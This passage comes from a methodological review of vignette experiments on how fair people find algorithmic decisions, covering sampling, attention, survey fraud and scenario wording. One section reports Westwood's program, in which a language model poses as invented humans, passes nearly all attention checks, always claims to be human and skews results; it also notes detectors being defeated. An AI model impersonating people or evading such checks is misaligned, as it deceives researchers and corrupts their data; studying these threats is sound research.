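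Other groups take part in numbers too small to analyse separately. Of the 1,193 participants in the experiments by Lima and colleagues, 172 were Black, so on average just over twenty Black participants read about each type of algorithm in each experiment. The researchers pooled everyone who did not identify as white to gain statistical power. This was reasonable, but the group includes Asian and Black Americans, whose experiences of hiring and the courts may be very different.

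A nationally representative sample solves neither problem. If 13% of Americans are Black, a sample of 1,000 that mirrors the country contains 130 Black people, or 65 in each of two conditions. If the estimated effect among them were 0.4 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.74, or from a trivial effect to a large one. The interval would be wider for Black women alone.

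Representative averages also give a small group little weight, in proportion to its size. If 2% of the population has been through an automated bail decision, and a biased system lowers their rating of the courts by 1.5 points and everyone else's by 0.3, the average drop is about 0.32 points. That figure is the right one for a government that wants to know how the public will react, but it doesn't show that the effect is five times as large among people who have faced such a system as among everyone else.

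It is less certain that affected people judge algorithms so differently. In the later bail survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who had attended a bail hearing rated using a defendant's juvenile record as less fair than other participants did, by 0.82 points for felonies and 0.70 for misdemeanours. Differences by gender, race and education were smaller, but the gap between very liberal and very conservative participants was larger. The bail-hearing result rests on about 48 people, and the researchers tested ten traits against eight facts, so one or two associations this strong could arise by chance. The people who had attended a hearing may also not have been defendants. They were hard to find, making up under 15% of the sample even though the team had specifically recruited people who had been to prison, served on a jury or been the victim of a crime.

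Some evidence counts against this objection. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, people who reported experience of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness before performance, though they were more likely to put it before privacy. Women and Black respondents rated fairness as more important than others did. "Experience of discrimination" is a very broad category that may include many people whom no algorithm has ever judged. The objection is right about who is missing, but the size of the resulting error is largely unknown.

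Researchers can address this by deliberately recruiting enough affected people to analyse their responses separately. Szafran and Bach mention a survey by van Nuenen and colleagues (2022) of 663 people from disadvantaged groups. Researchers can also add extra participants from the affected group to a general sample, then give those participants less weight when estimating the population average. This design can measure both what the public thinks and what affected people think. A larger representative sample could also do this, but it would be very expensive.

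### Outside the West

The evidence that effects carry over between samples comes from samples within one country, nearly always the same one. Few studies from outside the West are available for comparison. Starke and colleagues counted one study conducted in South Korea, one in China and four that covered several countries among the 39 in their 2021 preprint.

Effects, as well as levels, may differ between countries, partly because of the law. Lima and colleagues think that a hiring algorithm that favours marginalised groups would probably be illegal in the United States but might be permissible in the European Union. A participant who knows that a practice is illegal may call it unfair for that reason alone. The groups that suffer discrimination also differ, so a vignette about race in American courts may have no close equivalent elsewhere. Jakesch and colleagues expect people outside the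 West to disagree even more starkly about the values that AI should serve, although their own participants were all American.

New studies outside the West often change several things at once. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* used a bilingual survey of university students in Bangladesh, with scenarios about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. These scenarios suit a country where people meet algorithms mainly through their phones. But because American studies asked about bail and hiring programs instead, readers can't attribute differences between the results to culture. The students are also a convenience sample, as American students would be.

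Recruiting more widely through the same platforms helps only a little. The 66 South Africans in the study by Kleanthous and Kasinidou were fluent in English, had studied or were studying law, and had signed up to Prolific. In some ways they may be more like British law students than like most South Africans. To separate differences between countries from differences between samples, researchers would have to run the same experiment on comparable samples in several countries, using scenarios that make sense in all of them, and test whether the experimental effect differs by country.

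## Are the answers from online panels attentive, and are they human?

A panel can match the census and still give useless answers, because people can report their age, race and education truthfully and then click through the scenario without reading it. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) describe an influx of new workers to MTurk in March 2020 that made samples there more like the US population but less attentive. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, which covers 13,053 respondents, similarly reports that, across suppliers, samples with demographic quotas resembled the population better but often gave less valid answers. A researcher who switches from crowdworkers to a census-matched panel may therefore get a more representative sample but worse answers.

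### How carefully people answer

In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same eight-minute survey to American adults from five sources, including CloudResearch (which filters MTurk's workers), Qualtrics (which distributes surveys through other companies' panels) and a pool of psychology students. The survey contained attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them should get right. Participants also watched a 75-second video about sustainability and later had to choose the correct description of it from three options.

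| | MTurk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "strongly agree" when told to | 94% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| Solved 3 × 4 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| Recalled a colour named in the consent form | 76% | 96% | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| Recognised the video | 52% | 82% | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| Met all the quality criteria | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |
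| Surveys taken in the past week (median) | 15 | 40 | 13.5 | 5 | 2 |

*From Douglas and colleagues.*

MTurk workers did almost as well as Prolific participants on the two easiest checks, but much worse on the question about the video. Random guessing among the three descriptions would be right 33% of the time, so if everyone who had forgotten the video guessed at random, only about 28% of MTurk workers remembered it, compared with 75% on Prolific. A vignette study depends on people taking in a scenario, so the video question is probably the better guide to how well such a study would work. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) also suggests that simple checks miss a lot, since requiring participants to pass two of three checks removed hardly anyone from its MTurk sample.

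The 26% for MTurk may understate the share of careful respondents. To meet all the criteria, paid participants also needed a location that no other participant shared, and nearly half of the MTurk workers didn't have one. Sharing a location is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that someone answered carelessly.

The most recent large comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Companies that run their own panels supplied better answers on nearly every measure than marketplaces that pass surveys on to other suppliers. Prolific, which runs its own panel, funded the study, but it also came first in the comparison by Douglas and colleagues, who took no money from any platform.

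MTurk's own screening doesn't help much. It relies mainly on how often a worker's past tasks were rejected, and *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that academics are expected to pay everyone who finishes, however badly. Careless workers can therefore keep excellent ratings.

Participants who have taken many surveys may be less naive, even when they are attentive. CloudResearch's participants had taken a median of 800 surveys in the past year and gave some of the best answers in the table, so practice evidently doesn't make people careless. But someone who has already read several stories about hiring algorithms might guess that other participants are reading about a human recruiter, or might repeat an opinion formed in an earlier study. Attention checks can't detect this, and they may even favour such people, who know what the checks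 look like. Researchers can at least ask participants how many similar studies they have taken and test whether the effect differs with experience.

### What inattention does to an effect

Suppose that a share *p* of participants answer without regard to the condition. Their average rating is the same whether the text describes an algorithm or a human, so they contribute a difference of zero:

observed difference = (1 − *p*) × true difference + *p* × 0

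If 20% of participants are inattentive, a true difference of 0.60 scale points appears as 0.48. Detecting the smaller difference with the same reliability takes about 56% more participants (1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56), and the extra scatter from random answers raises that number further.

Morning Consult's *Replicating experimental findings with online panels* shows the pattern the formula predicts. The polling company repeated three published experiments on three online panels and found effects in the same direction as the originals but somewhat smaller. The effects grew significantly when it removed low-quality responses. Morning Consult sells survey research, so it has an interest in showing that its cleaning works.

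Inattention can also be mistaken for a difference between populations, such as the smaller outrage gap in Bigman and colleagues' British sample. If all their American Prolific participants had read the text properly, 38% of the British sample ignoring the condition would explain the whole difference (1 − 0.26 ÷ 0.42 = 0.38). That share seems too high, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference. Comparisons of effects across panels therefore need to compare attention too.

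The formula covers only differences between randomly assigned groups. Careless answers can also create false correlations between ratings, because some people choose nearly the same point on every scale. Kay (2025) describes MTurk data in which statements with opposite meanings correlated positively for this reason. Bigman and colleagues argued from Study 2 that perceived prejudice accounts for outrage at algorithmic bias, partly because the two ratings were positively correlated. Participants who drag every slider to the same place would strengthen that correlation. Bigman and colleagues' later experiment, which manipulated perceived prejudice, is less open to this objection.

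### Removing inattentive people without adding bias

Researchers can exclude people who fail the checks. This is safe if the checks come before random assignment, but it can bias the result if they come after the scenario, because the scenario may affect who fails.

Excluding participants who fail a comprehension question can create a false effect. In a hypothetical study, half the participants in each condition distrust technology and rate every decision 3 out of 7, while the other half rate every decision 5, whether an algorithm or a human decides. The true effect is therefore zero. But the algorithm version of the text is more technical, and 40% of the distrustful participants who read it lose interest and fail a question about it. Everyone else passes. After exclusions, the average rating is still 4 in the human condition, but it is (0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 5) ÷ 0.8 = 4.25 in the algorithm condition.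 The exclusions alone make participants appear to prefer algorithms by a quarter of a point.

This could easily happen with real materials such as the AeonTech vignette, whose algorithm version is more technical. A researcher whose only attention checks come late can keep everyone in the analysis and accept a diluted estimate, since the direction of the bias is at least known.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Prolific participants to act as jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI. Participants took two attention checks before the team randomly assigned the legal rule whose effect it wanted to measure, so dropping people who failed both could not distort the comparison between rules. It could still distort comparisons between scenarios, which the team had assigned before the checks. The pass mark was lenient,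 at 60% on nine to twelve yes-or-no questions, so someone clicking at random would pass at least one check, and stay in the study, roughly 35% to 60% of the time.

A few early attention checks seem to be enough. The comparison of nine samples found that two checks near the start improved the validity of the answers without making the sample less representative. Response speed is a poor substitute for these checks. Rettig and Blom (2024) studied whether members of a probability panel read a treatment text, and concluded that time limits systematically misclassify fast readers as inattentive.

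### Answers written with a chatbot

Some participants now answer with help from large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about 34% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI to answer open-ended survey questions.

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) recorded what 250 people typed, copied and pasted while answering a survey about drones. They suspected people of using AI if they copied the survey's text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of Prolific participants (four out of fifty) and 84% of MTurk workers. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, so people may be more candid about their general habits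 than about the survey they are answering.

Only 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants, although every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They think that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest inattentively. That would be a problem for research on algorithms, where Lee and others have used participants' written reasons to interpret their ratings. A chatbot may have written a participant's explanation of why machines lack intuition, while the participant chose the rating at random.

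Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent AI use. When they asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four to none, although that could be chance. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of workers may have used AI anyway, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

### Respondents with no human behind them

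In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that can complete a whole survey by itself. It reads each question, has a language model choose an answer, and enters it. For every run, Westwood gave the program an invented identity, including age, race, income and political party. The program also kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. Most tests used o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

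Westwood gave 300 of these invented people 20 standard attention checks each. They made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. They also declined almost all tasks that few humans could do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. Each survey cost about five cents to complete, while a typical survey pays respondents $1.50.

Westwood then repeated a political science experiment in which Americans say whether they would support a military strike on another country. Half the respondents read that the country is a democracy, and the other half read that it is not.

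| Support for a strike | Not a democracy | Democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants in an earlier replication | 50% | 41% | 9 points |
| Westwood's program | 57% | 23% | 34 points |

When asked what the study was about, the program identified the hypothesis in over 84% of trials. Westwood concludes that it inferred what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. It might instead have relied on a caricature of American opinion, which would exaggerate the effect in the same way. The exaggeration also varies by topic. It was only about three points in a second experiment, on welfare.

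Answers like these do more damage than random ones. Let *q* be the share of automated answers and *M* the effect among them:

observed effect = (1 − *q*) × human effect + *q* × *M*

If one answer in ten is random, *M* is zero and a true effect of 9 points shrinks to about 8. If one in ten comes from a program like Westwood's, the measured effect is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5 points. Even if the human effect were zero, the study would still show an effect of 3.4 points. A larger sample compensates for random noise, but it would only make this wrong estimate look more certain. A replication on the same platform would reproduce the error. Attention checks can increase the error, because they remove careless humans and leave the program's answers in, which raises *q*.

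### How many automated respondents are there?

Westwood showed that a program can complete surveys, but not that many do, as Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reply to Westwood*. A fraudster would also have to get the program onto a panel and keep it there while the panel company checks identities, devices and patterns of behaviour over many surveys. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's article, rejected the reply. The point is sound, even though one of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

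Estimates of how often survey responses are automated vary. The ten-platform study flagged 11% to 16% of MTurk responses as automated and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool correctly classified all 125 automated surveys and all 124 human ones in a trial. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool. The trial also used only five AI systems, one of them Prolific's own, so it doesn't show how well the tool would detect a program designed to evade it.

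*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may be humans who used chatbots or paid less attention than they would with a researcher in the room. Automated answers are probably still rare on the better platforms, though the evidence doesn't justify a figure as precise as "under 1%". Every recent estimate for MTurk is bad enough that researchers should not use it without heavy filtering.

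Platforms have responded by adding checks. Prolific introduced a test for AI-written text in May 2025 and one for automated respondents in February 2026, according to *AI agent debate*, by its chief executive, Bradley, and Prolific's *Authenticity checks*. Researchers are finding it hard to detect AI from text alone. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) reports that existing detectors easily catch naive AI use but do little better than chance when a program imitates a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural clues worked better, although a program can be given targeted instructions that defeat any single clue.

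Asking respondents whether they are human may catch AI agents that no one has tried to disguise. Xu and Malkin found that commercial AI agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for humans. Westwood's program, which was instructed to act as a person, always claimed to be human. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting in two stages, with a broad first survey and then a main study open only to those who answered the first one well. This also puts every exclusion before random assignment.

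### What language models would add to studies of algorithms

Answers written by language models are an unusually serious problem for studies of algorithm aversion, because the models have their own patterns of response to questions about algorithms. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight models in mid-2024 with methods from two well-known studies of people.

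The researchers first had each model rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from 1 to 100. All eight models gave the human higher average ratings, by between 5 and 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better one in half the trials, so an unbiased chooser would have picked it half the time. When the task was predicting whether offenders would reoffend, the models picked the algorithm in 70% of trials. Six of the eight models favoured humans in their ratings and algorithms in their bets.

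Answers from these models would have made people seem more averse to algorithms in a rating study and less averse in a betting study. A researcher comparing the two studies might have concluded that people's stated views differ from their behavior, even though the models' answers caused part of the difference.

In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated the tests with six newer models and found a different pattern. The average difference in trust was close to zero, and only GPT-5 showed a significant gap, in favour of the algorithm. The newer models were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and there was only borderline evidence that they still preferred algorithms.

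This could create a false trend. Suppose that people rate humans 10 points above algorithms and never change their minds, while a tenth of all answers come from language models. If the 2024 models' answers show a gap of 20 points and the 2026 models' answers show none, surveys would find a gap of 11 points in 2024 and 9 in 2026. The public would appear to be warming to algorithms. If only one answer in a hundred were automated, the gaps would be 10.1 and 9.9 points, a negligible difference.

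Bo and colleagues asked about trust in competent algorithms and didn't give the models invented identities. So we can't infer from their results how much outrage an automated respondent would report at a program that scores women lower, or whether it would exaggerate the difference between its reactions to humans and machines, as Westwood's program did with democracies.

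## How much does the result depend on the way a scenario is written?

Participants can judge only the scenario they are given, however carefully they read it. Two researchers who ask similar participants the same question can therefore get different results if one shows each person a single version of the scenario and the other shows several, or if a word suggests more than the researcher intended.

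### Seeing one version or several

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied whether the way a company explains an automated decision changes how fair people think it is. They wrote short cases in which a computer turns somebody down. In one, Sarah, a 35-year-old driver, fails to qualify for the cheapest car insurance. They compared four styles of explanation. An "input influence" explanation lists how much each fact counted for or against the person. A "sensitivity" explanation describes what would have to be different for the decision to change. A "case-based" explanation describes a similar past customer, such as Claire, who had an accident the following year. A "demographic" explanation gives statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation.

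In a laboratory study, 19 people thought aloud while judging 15 cases that were explained in various styles, and they paid close attention to the details. One approved of a loan refusal because the explanation told the applicant how much more income would have been enough. The same person objected to a case-based explanation because one employee's poor performance doesn't mean a similar employee will also do badly.

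The team then recruited 325 people in Britain through Prolific for a between-subjects study. Each participant read twelve cases, all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The style made little difference to their answers, except on whether the process was fair in the loan cases (p = .046) and whether the computer had considered appropriate factors (p = .001).

In a within-subjects study, where each participant sees every condition, 65 people read about applicants rejected by four different lenders or insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style. This time the style affected ratings of the process and the factors for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether people thought the applicant deserved the outcome. Case-based explanations most consistently received the worst ratings.

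Judging options one at a time is called separate evaluation, and judging them side by side is called joint evaluation. Joint evaluation can create a difference because it gives people a standard for comparison. Someone who reads only about Claire may not wonder what a better explanation would look like, and so judges the decision mostly on Sarah's driving record. The story about Claire seems unhelpful next to an explanation of what Sarah could change. Binns and colleagues suggest that participants who kept seeing one style got used to it and paid more attention to the cases.

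A within-subjects study can also detect smaller differences, because it compares people with themselves. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a person's ratings of two versions correlate at 0.6. If 65 people rate both versions, a true difference of 0.3 is about 2.7 standard errors, which is significant. With two separate groups of 65, the same difference is only 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. This extra sensitivity probably explains little of the contrast Binns and colleagues found. Their reported statistics suggest that they analysed the within-subjects ratings as if each came from a different person, which loses most of the advantage.

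Neither online study matches the experience of someone who gets one rejection letter and reads it once. The between-subjects study comes closer, although its participants saw the same style twelve times. Joint evaluation is more realistic for a borrower who applies to several lenders, as Binns and colleagues point out, or for an official choosing between systems. Similarly, participants who rate both a human and an algorithm are close to stating which they would prefer, a choice that a rejected applicant seldom has in mind.

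### What else "an algorithm decided" conveys

Even when each participant reads only one version of a scenario, the versions may differ in more ways than the researcher intended. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give an example from experiments like the one on military strikes that Westwood's program completed. People who read that the other country is "a democracy" also become more likely to think it is in Europe, and they may oppose the attack for that reason. Two versions are information equivalent if they lead readers to the same beliefs about everything except the factor under study. Random assignment can't guarantee this, because the text itself produces the extra beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments in political science and found that researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14% of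 them.

Replacing "a manager" with "an algorithm" may suggest to participants that the process is cheap, consistent and impersonal, that the company is large, or that nobody will listen to a complaint. Biały and colleagues note that Lee's participants associated algorithms with efficiency and objectivity even for the mechanical tasks. In the laboratory study by Binns and colleagues, one participant called an automated promotion decision impersonal and another complained that it lacked any sense of negotiation. Szafran and Bach needed 23 categories to sort the reasons people gave for their fairness ratings in 3,697 written answers. The reasons included poor data and effects on society as well as the properties of AI.

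The measured difference between the two versions therefore has at least two parts:

observed difference = effect of the algorithm itself + (change in a background belief × effect of that belief)

Suppose that 20% of readers assume a rejected applicant can't appeal when a manager decides, and 60% assume this when an algorithm decides. If the assumption lowers perceived fairness by one point, it adds 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points to the gap in average perceived fairness between the two versions. If a study found a gap of 0.7 points, beliefs about appeals would account for more than half of it.

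Sometimes researchers add the extra information on purpose. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 MTurk workers about public decisions made by a human, an algorithm or both. In the version with only an algorithm, participants read that no human could override it. Lower ratings for that version could reflect dislike of the algorithm or of a decision that nobody can correct.

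Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurate they expected each procedure to be, a belief that the scenario's text might change. Participants expected the most accuracy when a human always did a separate analysis alongside the algorithm's (5.2 out of 7). They expected a human alone (4.90) and an algorithm alone (4.83) to be about equally accurate. Expected accuracy explained much of why they thought the combination fairer than a human alone, but not why they thought the algorithm alone less fair.

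Whether it is a problem that a scenario prompts extra beliefs depends on the research question. If software makes screening cheaper and people resent that, the resentment is part of the effect of introducing software, and a government that wants to predict public reactions should include it. But a study testing whether people object to machines as such needs to compare scenarios in which screening costs the same. Beliefs about what the company was like before it bought the software are a problem in either case.

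Researchers can check for such beliefs with a placebo test, which asks about things the treatment shouldn't change. After a hiring scenario, they could ask participants how many people the company employs and how it treated women in the past. If the answers differ between versions, the versions were not equivalent.

Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Stating background details, such as whether applicants can appeal, evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. The third remedy was to include random assignment in the story. For example, a company might send half of its applications at random to software and half to a recruiter, so that readers learn nothing about the company from which one assessed Alex. This tended to even out all the background beliefs. In a hiring story,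 however, every reader would learn about the alternative, which brings back some of the effects of joint evaluation, and some readers might object to the random assignment.

### Why one hiring story cannot stand for hiring

Lee's result for hiring comes from one story about an applicant to a high-tech company. Readers might have reacted differently to a hospital recruiting nurses or a supermarket recruiting cashiers. Using several examples of the same category is called stimulus sampling. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) use research on child witnesses to show why it matters. Several studies had compared videos of a child and an adult giving the same scripted testimony. Some found that mock jurors believed the child less, some that they believed the child more, and others found no difference.

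Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Witnesses of the same age differed in credibility far more than the age groups did, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Most of the earlier studies had compared one child with one adult. Wells and Windschitl argue that the functional sample size in such a study is one, however many participants it has.

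The problem is less severe when the story stays the same and only the decision-maker changes. Lee's comparison of a human and an algorithm screening Alex is sound for that story, but the result may not hold for others. Lee's broader conclusion, about tasks that need human or mechanical skills, is more vulnerable because it rests on only two stories of each kind. In the AeonTech scenario, one product called SigmaEvalu8 represents all algorithms and one HR specialist represents all humans. Differences between the stories might also explain why Bigman and colleagues found less outrage at algorithms than at humans, while Surdel and colleagues found that people saw an algorithm as more sexist.

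Recruiting more participants doesn't make up for using too few scenarios. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* explains that, with a limited set of stimuli, the chance of detecting a real effect typically never approaches 100%, however many people take part. Its example is the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take more risks than individuals. Nearly all the research on it used one set of scenarios, which later proved highly unrepresentative.

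Suppose that, across all possible hiring stories, people rate humans an average of 0.5 points fairer than algorithms, and that this gap has a standard deviation of 0.4 points between stories. If the gaps follow a bell curve, people would on average rate the algorithm fairer in about one story in ten, even if a researcher measured every gap perfectly. The uncertainty from the choice of stories is 0.4 ÷ √*k*, where *k* is the number of stories, so it falls from 0.4 with one story to 0.2 with four and 0.1 with sixteen.

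Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used three scenarios, in which officials had to predict where violent crime would occur, which school applicants would graduate, or where refugees would find work.

| | Human alone | Human and algorithm both analyse every case | Human usually relies on the algorithm | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
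| Refugee matching | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |

*Mean perceived fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, from Hermstrüwer and Langenbach.*

Participants showed clear algorithm aversion in the school admissions scenario but none in the policing scenario, so a study using only one of them would have reached a conclusion that depended on which it chose. The gap between the human's and the algorithm's ratings disappeared in policing mainly because participants rated the human lower. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. They also note that the school scenario has an admissions board where the others have a single official, so this difference, rather than the school setting, may explain the result.

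The results also vary by story in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a larger study of 4,250 German adults recruited to match the population in age, gender and education. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wants to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wants a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. The letters announcing the decisions came from a human or an automated system and gave different kinds of reasons, or none.

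| Reasons given | Asylum seeker | Daycare | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule only | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.17 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the outcome | +0.80 | +1.06 | +0.90 |
| Rule, and why this application failed | +0.63 | +1.46 | +0.96 |

*Increase in perceived fairness on a seven-point scale compared with giving no reasons, from Henning and Langenbach. Human and automated decisions combined.*

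Averaged over the three stories, the two kinds of individual reasons worked equally well. But in the daycare story, telling the mother why she had failed worked significantly better than telling her what would have changed the outcome. The wording may explain this. The first explanation was that her chosen centres had no places, and the second was that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away, which sounds like a reproach.

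Individual reasons also reduced the gap between human and automated decisions by different amounts in different stories. In the university story, they almost eliminated the gap, leaving 0.06 or 0.08 points depending on the kind of reason. In the daycare story, gaps of 0.26 and 0.36 points remained, both statistically significant.

Both studies gave each participant all three stories but only one kind of decision-maker. This is a good design because it varies the story without prompting people to compare humans with algorithms. It had a small drawback in the American study, where average ratings fell from 5.05 for the first story to 4.78 for the third, but they fell by a similar amount for every procedure.

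Three stories can show that results vary, but they are too few to estimate an average for public decisions in general. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, presented 7,651 people with decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Giving a human the final say over an algorithm's recommendation eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely reviewed it. In the earlier school admissions story, a human who usually relied on the algorithm scored significantly lower than a human alone. Light human review may satisfy people in court cases but not in school admissions, though the two studies also used different texts.

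Researchers disagree about the purpose of using several stories. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn and two colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose stimuli to secure internal validity, meaning that the study measures the effect of what it set out to vary, rather than to make the average effect resemble that of stimuli they left out. For a study of algorithms, this could mean writing one story in which the software is cheap and another in which it costs more than the staff it replaces. If people dislike the algorithm equally in both, its low price isn't the reason. This approach seems more practical than drawing a random sample of hiring stories, since no list of them exists.

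### Bias that the text announces

Readers of vignettes about discrimination usually learn about it from the text, whereas a woman rejected by a biased program sees only her own rejection. In their experiments on hiring and bail, Lima and colleagues made the bias explicit so that results wouldn't depend on how well participants could detect it. Participants in the discriminatory condition read that the algorithm prioritised people from historically favoured groups and was more likely to recommend them than others with similar qualifications or criminal records. This is a sensible way to study what people think of discrimination, but it doesn't test whether they would notice it.

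Leaving out whether people would notice the bias can distort comparisons between humans and algorithms. Suppose that learning about bias lowers perceived fairness by 2.4 points if a recruiter is responsible and by 2.0 if an algorithm is. A vignette study would find fairly similar reactions. But if three in ten applicants notice the recruiter's bias and only one in ten notices the algorithm's, the average drops across all applicants are 0.72 and 0.20, so the reaction to the algorithm is less than a third as strong. People could also notice the algorithm's bias more often, since an auditor can test a program on thousands of invented applicants more easily than they can test a recruiter.

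The size of the reaction also depends on what the comparison group reads. In the experiments by Lima and colleagues, participants rated the even-handed algorithm as fairer than the control group rated an algorithm with unstated preferences, so the measured penalty for discrimination is larger when the even-handed algorithm is the baseline. Perhaps people assume that an algorithm is somewhat biased when its preferences are unstated. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* suggests another possibility.

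According to a 2024 paper, telling only one group about something, such as corruption, may change what people in that group pay attention to as well as what they know. Participants who read about equal treatment may simply have been thinking more about fairness.

Lima and colleagues' vignettes didn't name the groups that the algorithm favoured or harmed, so participants had to imagine them. When asked which groups in their country had been marginalised, 81.6% mentioned racial minorities and 23.1% mentioned women or men. Although the bail and hiring experiments used almost the same wording, participants mentioned race and low income more often in the bail experiment, and gender and sexual orientation more often in the hiring experiment.

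Support changed with the setting too. In hiring, participants on average preferred an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups to one that favoured privileged groups. In bail decisions, participants rated the two about equally badly. Lima and colleagues suggest that giving some people priority makes more sense in hiring because applicants compete for a job, whereas defendants don't compete for bail. But the two experiments used separate samples, and the bail participants were slightly older and more conservative. Each setting also had only one story.

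Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that hiring or bail decisions had long disadvantaged certain groups, but this did not significantly change their ratings of any of the algorithms. Researchers therefore can't assume that adding context to a vignette will change how people interpret it.

Bias announced in a scenario can also be more blatant than real bias. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, some participants read an explanation that openly attributed an AI system's decision to something like gender or race. They blamed the developers and users more, but not the system itself. Few companies would let a system give such an explanation. Amazon's program penalised phrases that women were more likely to use, which is harder to recognise as discrimination.

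### Guessing what the researcher wants

When a scenario explicitly describes discrimination, participants can also easily guess what the study is about. They might then give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson tested this by repeating five political science experiments with over 12,000 participants and telling a random subset what the researchers intended. This did not change the treatment effects.

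If telling people the purpose of a study makes no difference, letting them guess it should rarely matter much. This finding may not extend to automated respondents, since Westwood's program usually identified the hypothesis and produced an exaggerated effect. It also doesn't rule out social desirability bias, where people give answers that make them look good. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have condemned the discriminatory algorithm partly for this reason. But they point out that the paragraphs about historical injustice had no effect, even though they made it almost explicit which answers would seem virtuous.

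### The case for vignettes

Researchers can fix many of these faults by rewriting the text, which takes much less work than rebuilding a working system. They can add a second story, state whether applicants can appeal, or remove the announcement of bias, and see how responses change. A vignette also gives everyone the same decision to judge, whereas a general question about whether AI is fair leaves respondents to imagine their own.

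Vignettes also let researchers vary many things at once. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) combines two perspectives, three purposes of writing and four further factors with two levels each, for 96 possible scenarios (2 × 3 × 2⁴). Henning and Langenbach collected 12,750 sets of ratings on 30 combinations of story, reasons and decision-maker, which is more versions than any public authority would run of its admissions procedure for a researcher.

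Invented scenarios let researchers study systems that don't yet exist or would be wrong to build. Binns and colleagues used them because hardly any real system offered the explanations they wanted to test. An experimenter can't ethically let a program deny people bail because of their race, but can ask what people would think of such a program. Lima and colleagues studied a discriminatory bail algorithm this way for £1.20 per participant.

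## Do people react to real discrimination as they say they would?

People who read a vignette react to a hypothetical event. Psychologists have measured the resulting hypothetical bias most directly for sexism and racism by humans. They stage an incident in front of some people, ask others to imagine it, and compare the two groups' reactions.

### Harassing questions in a job interview

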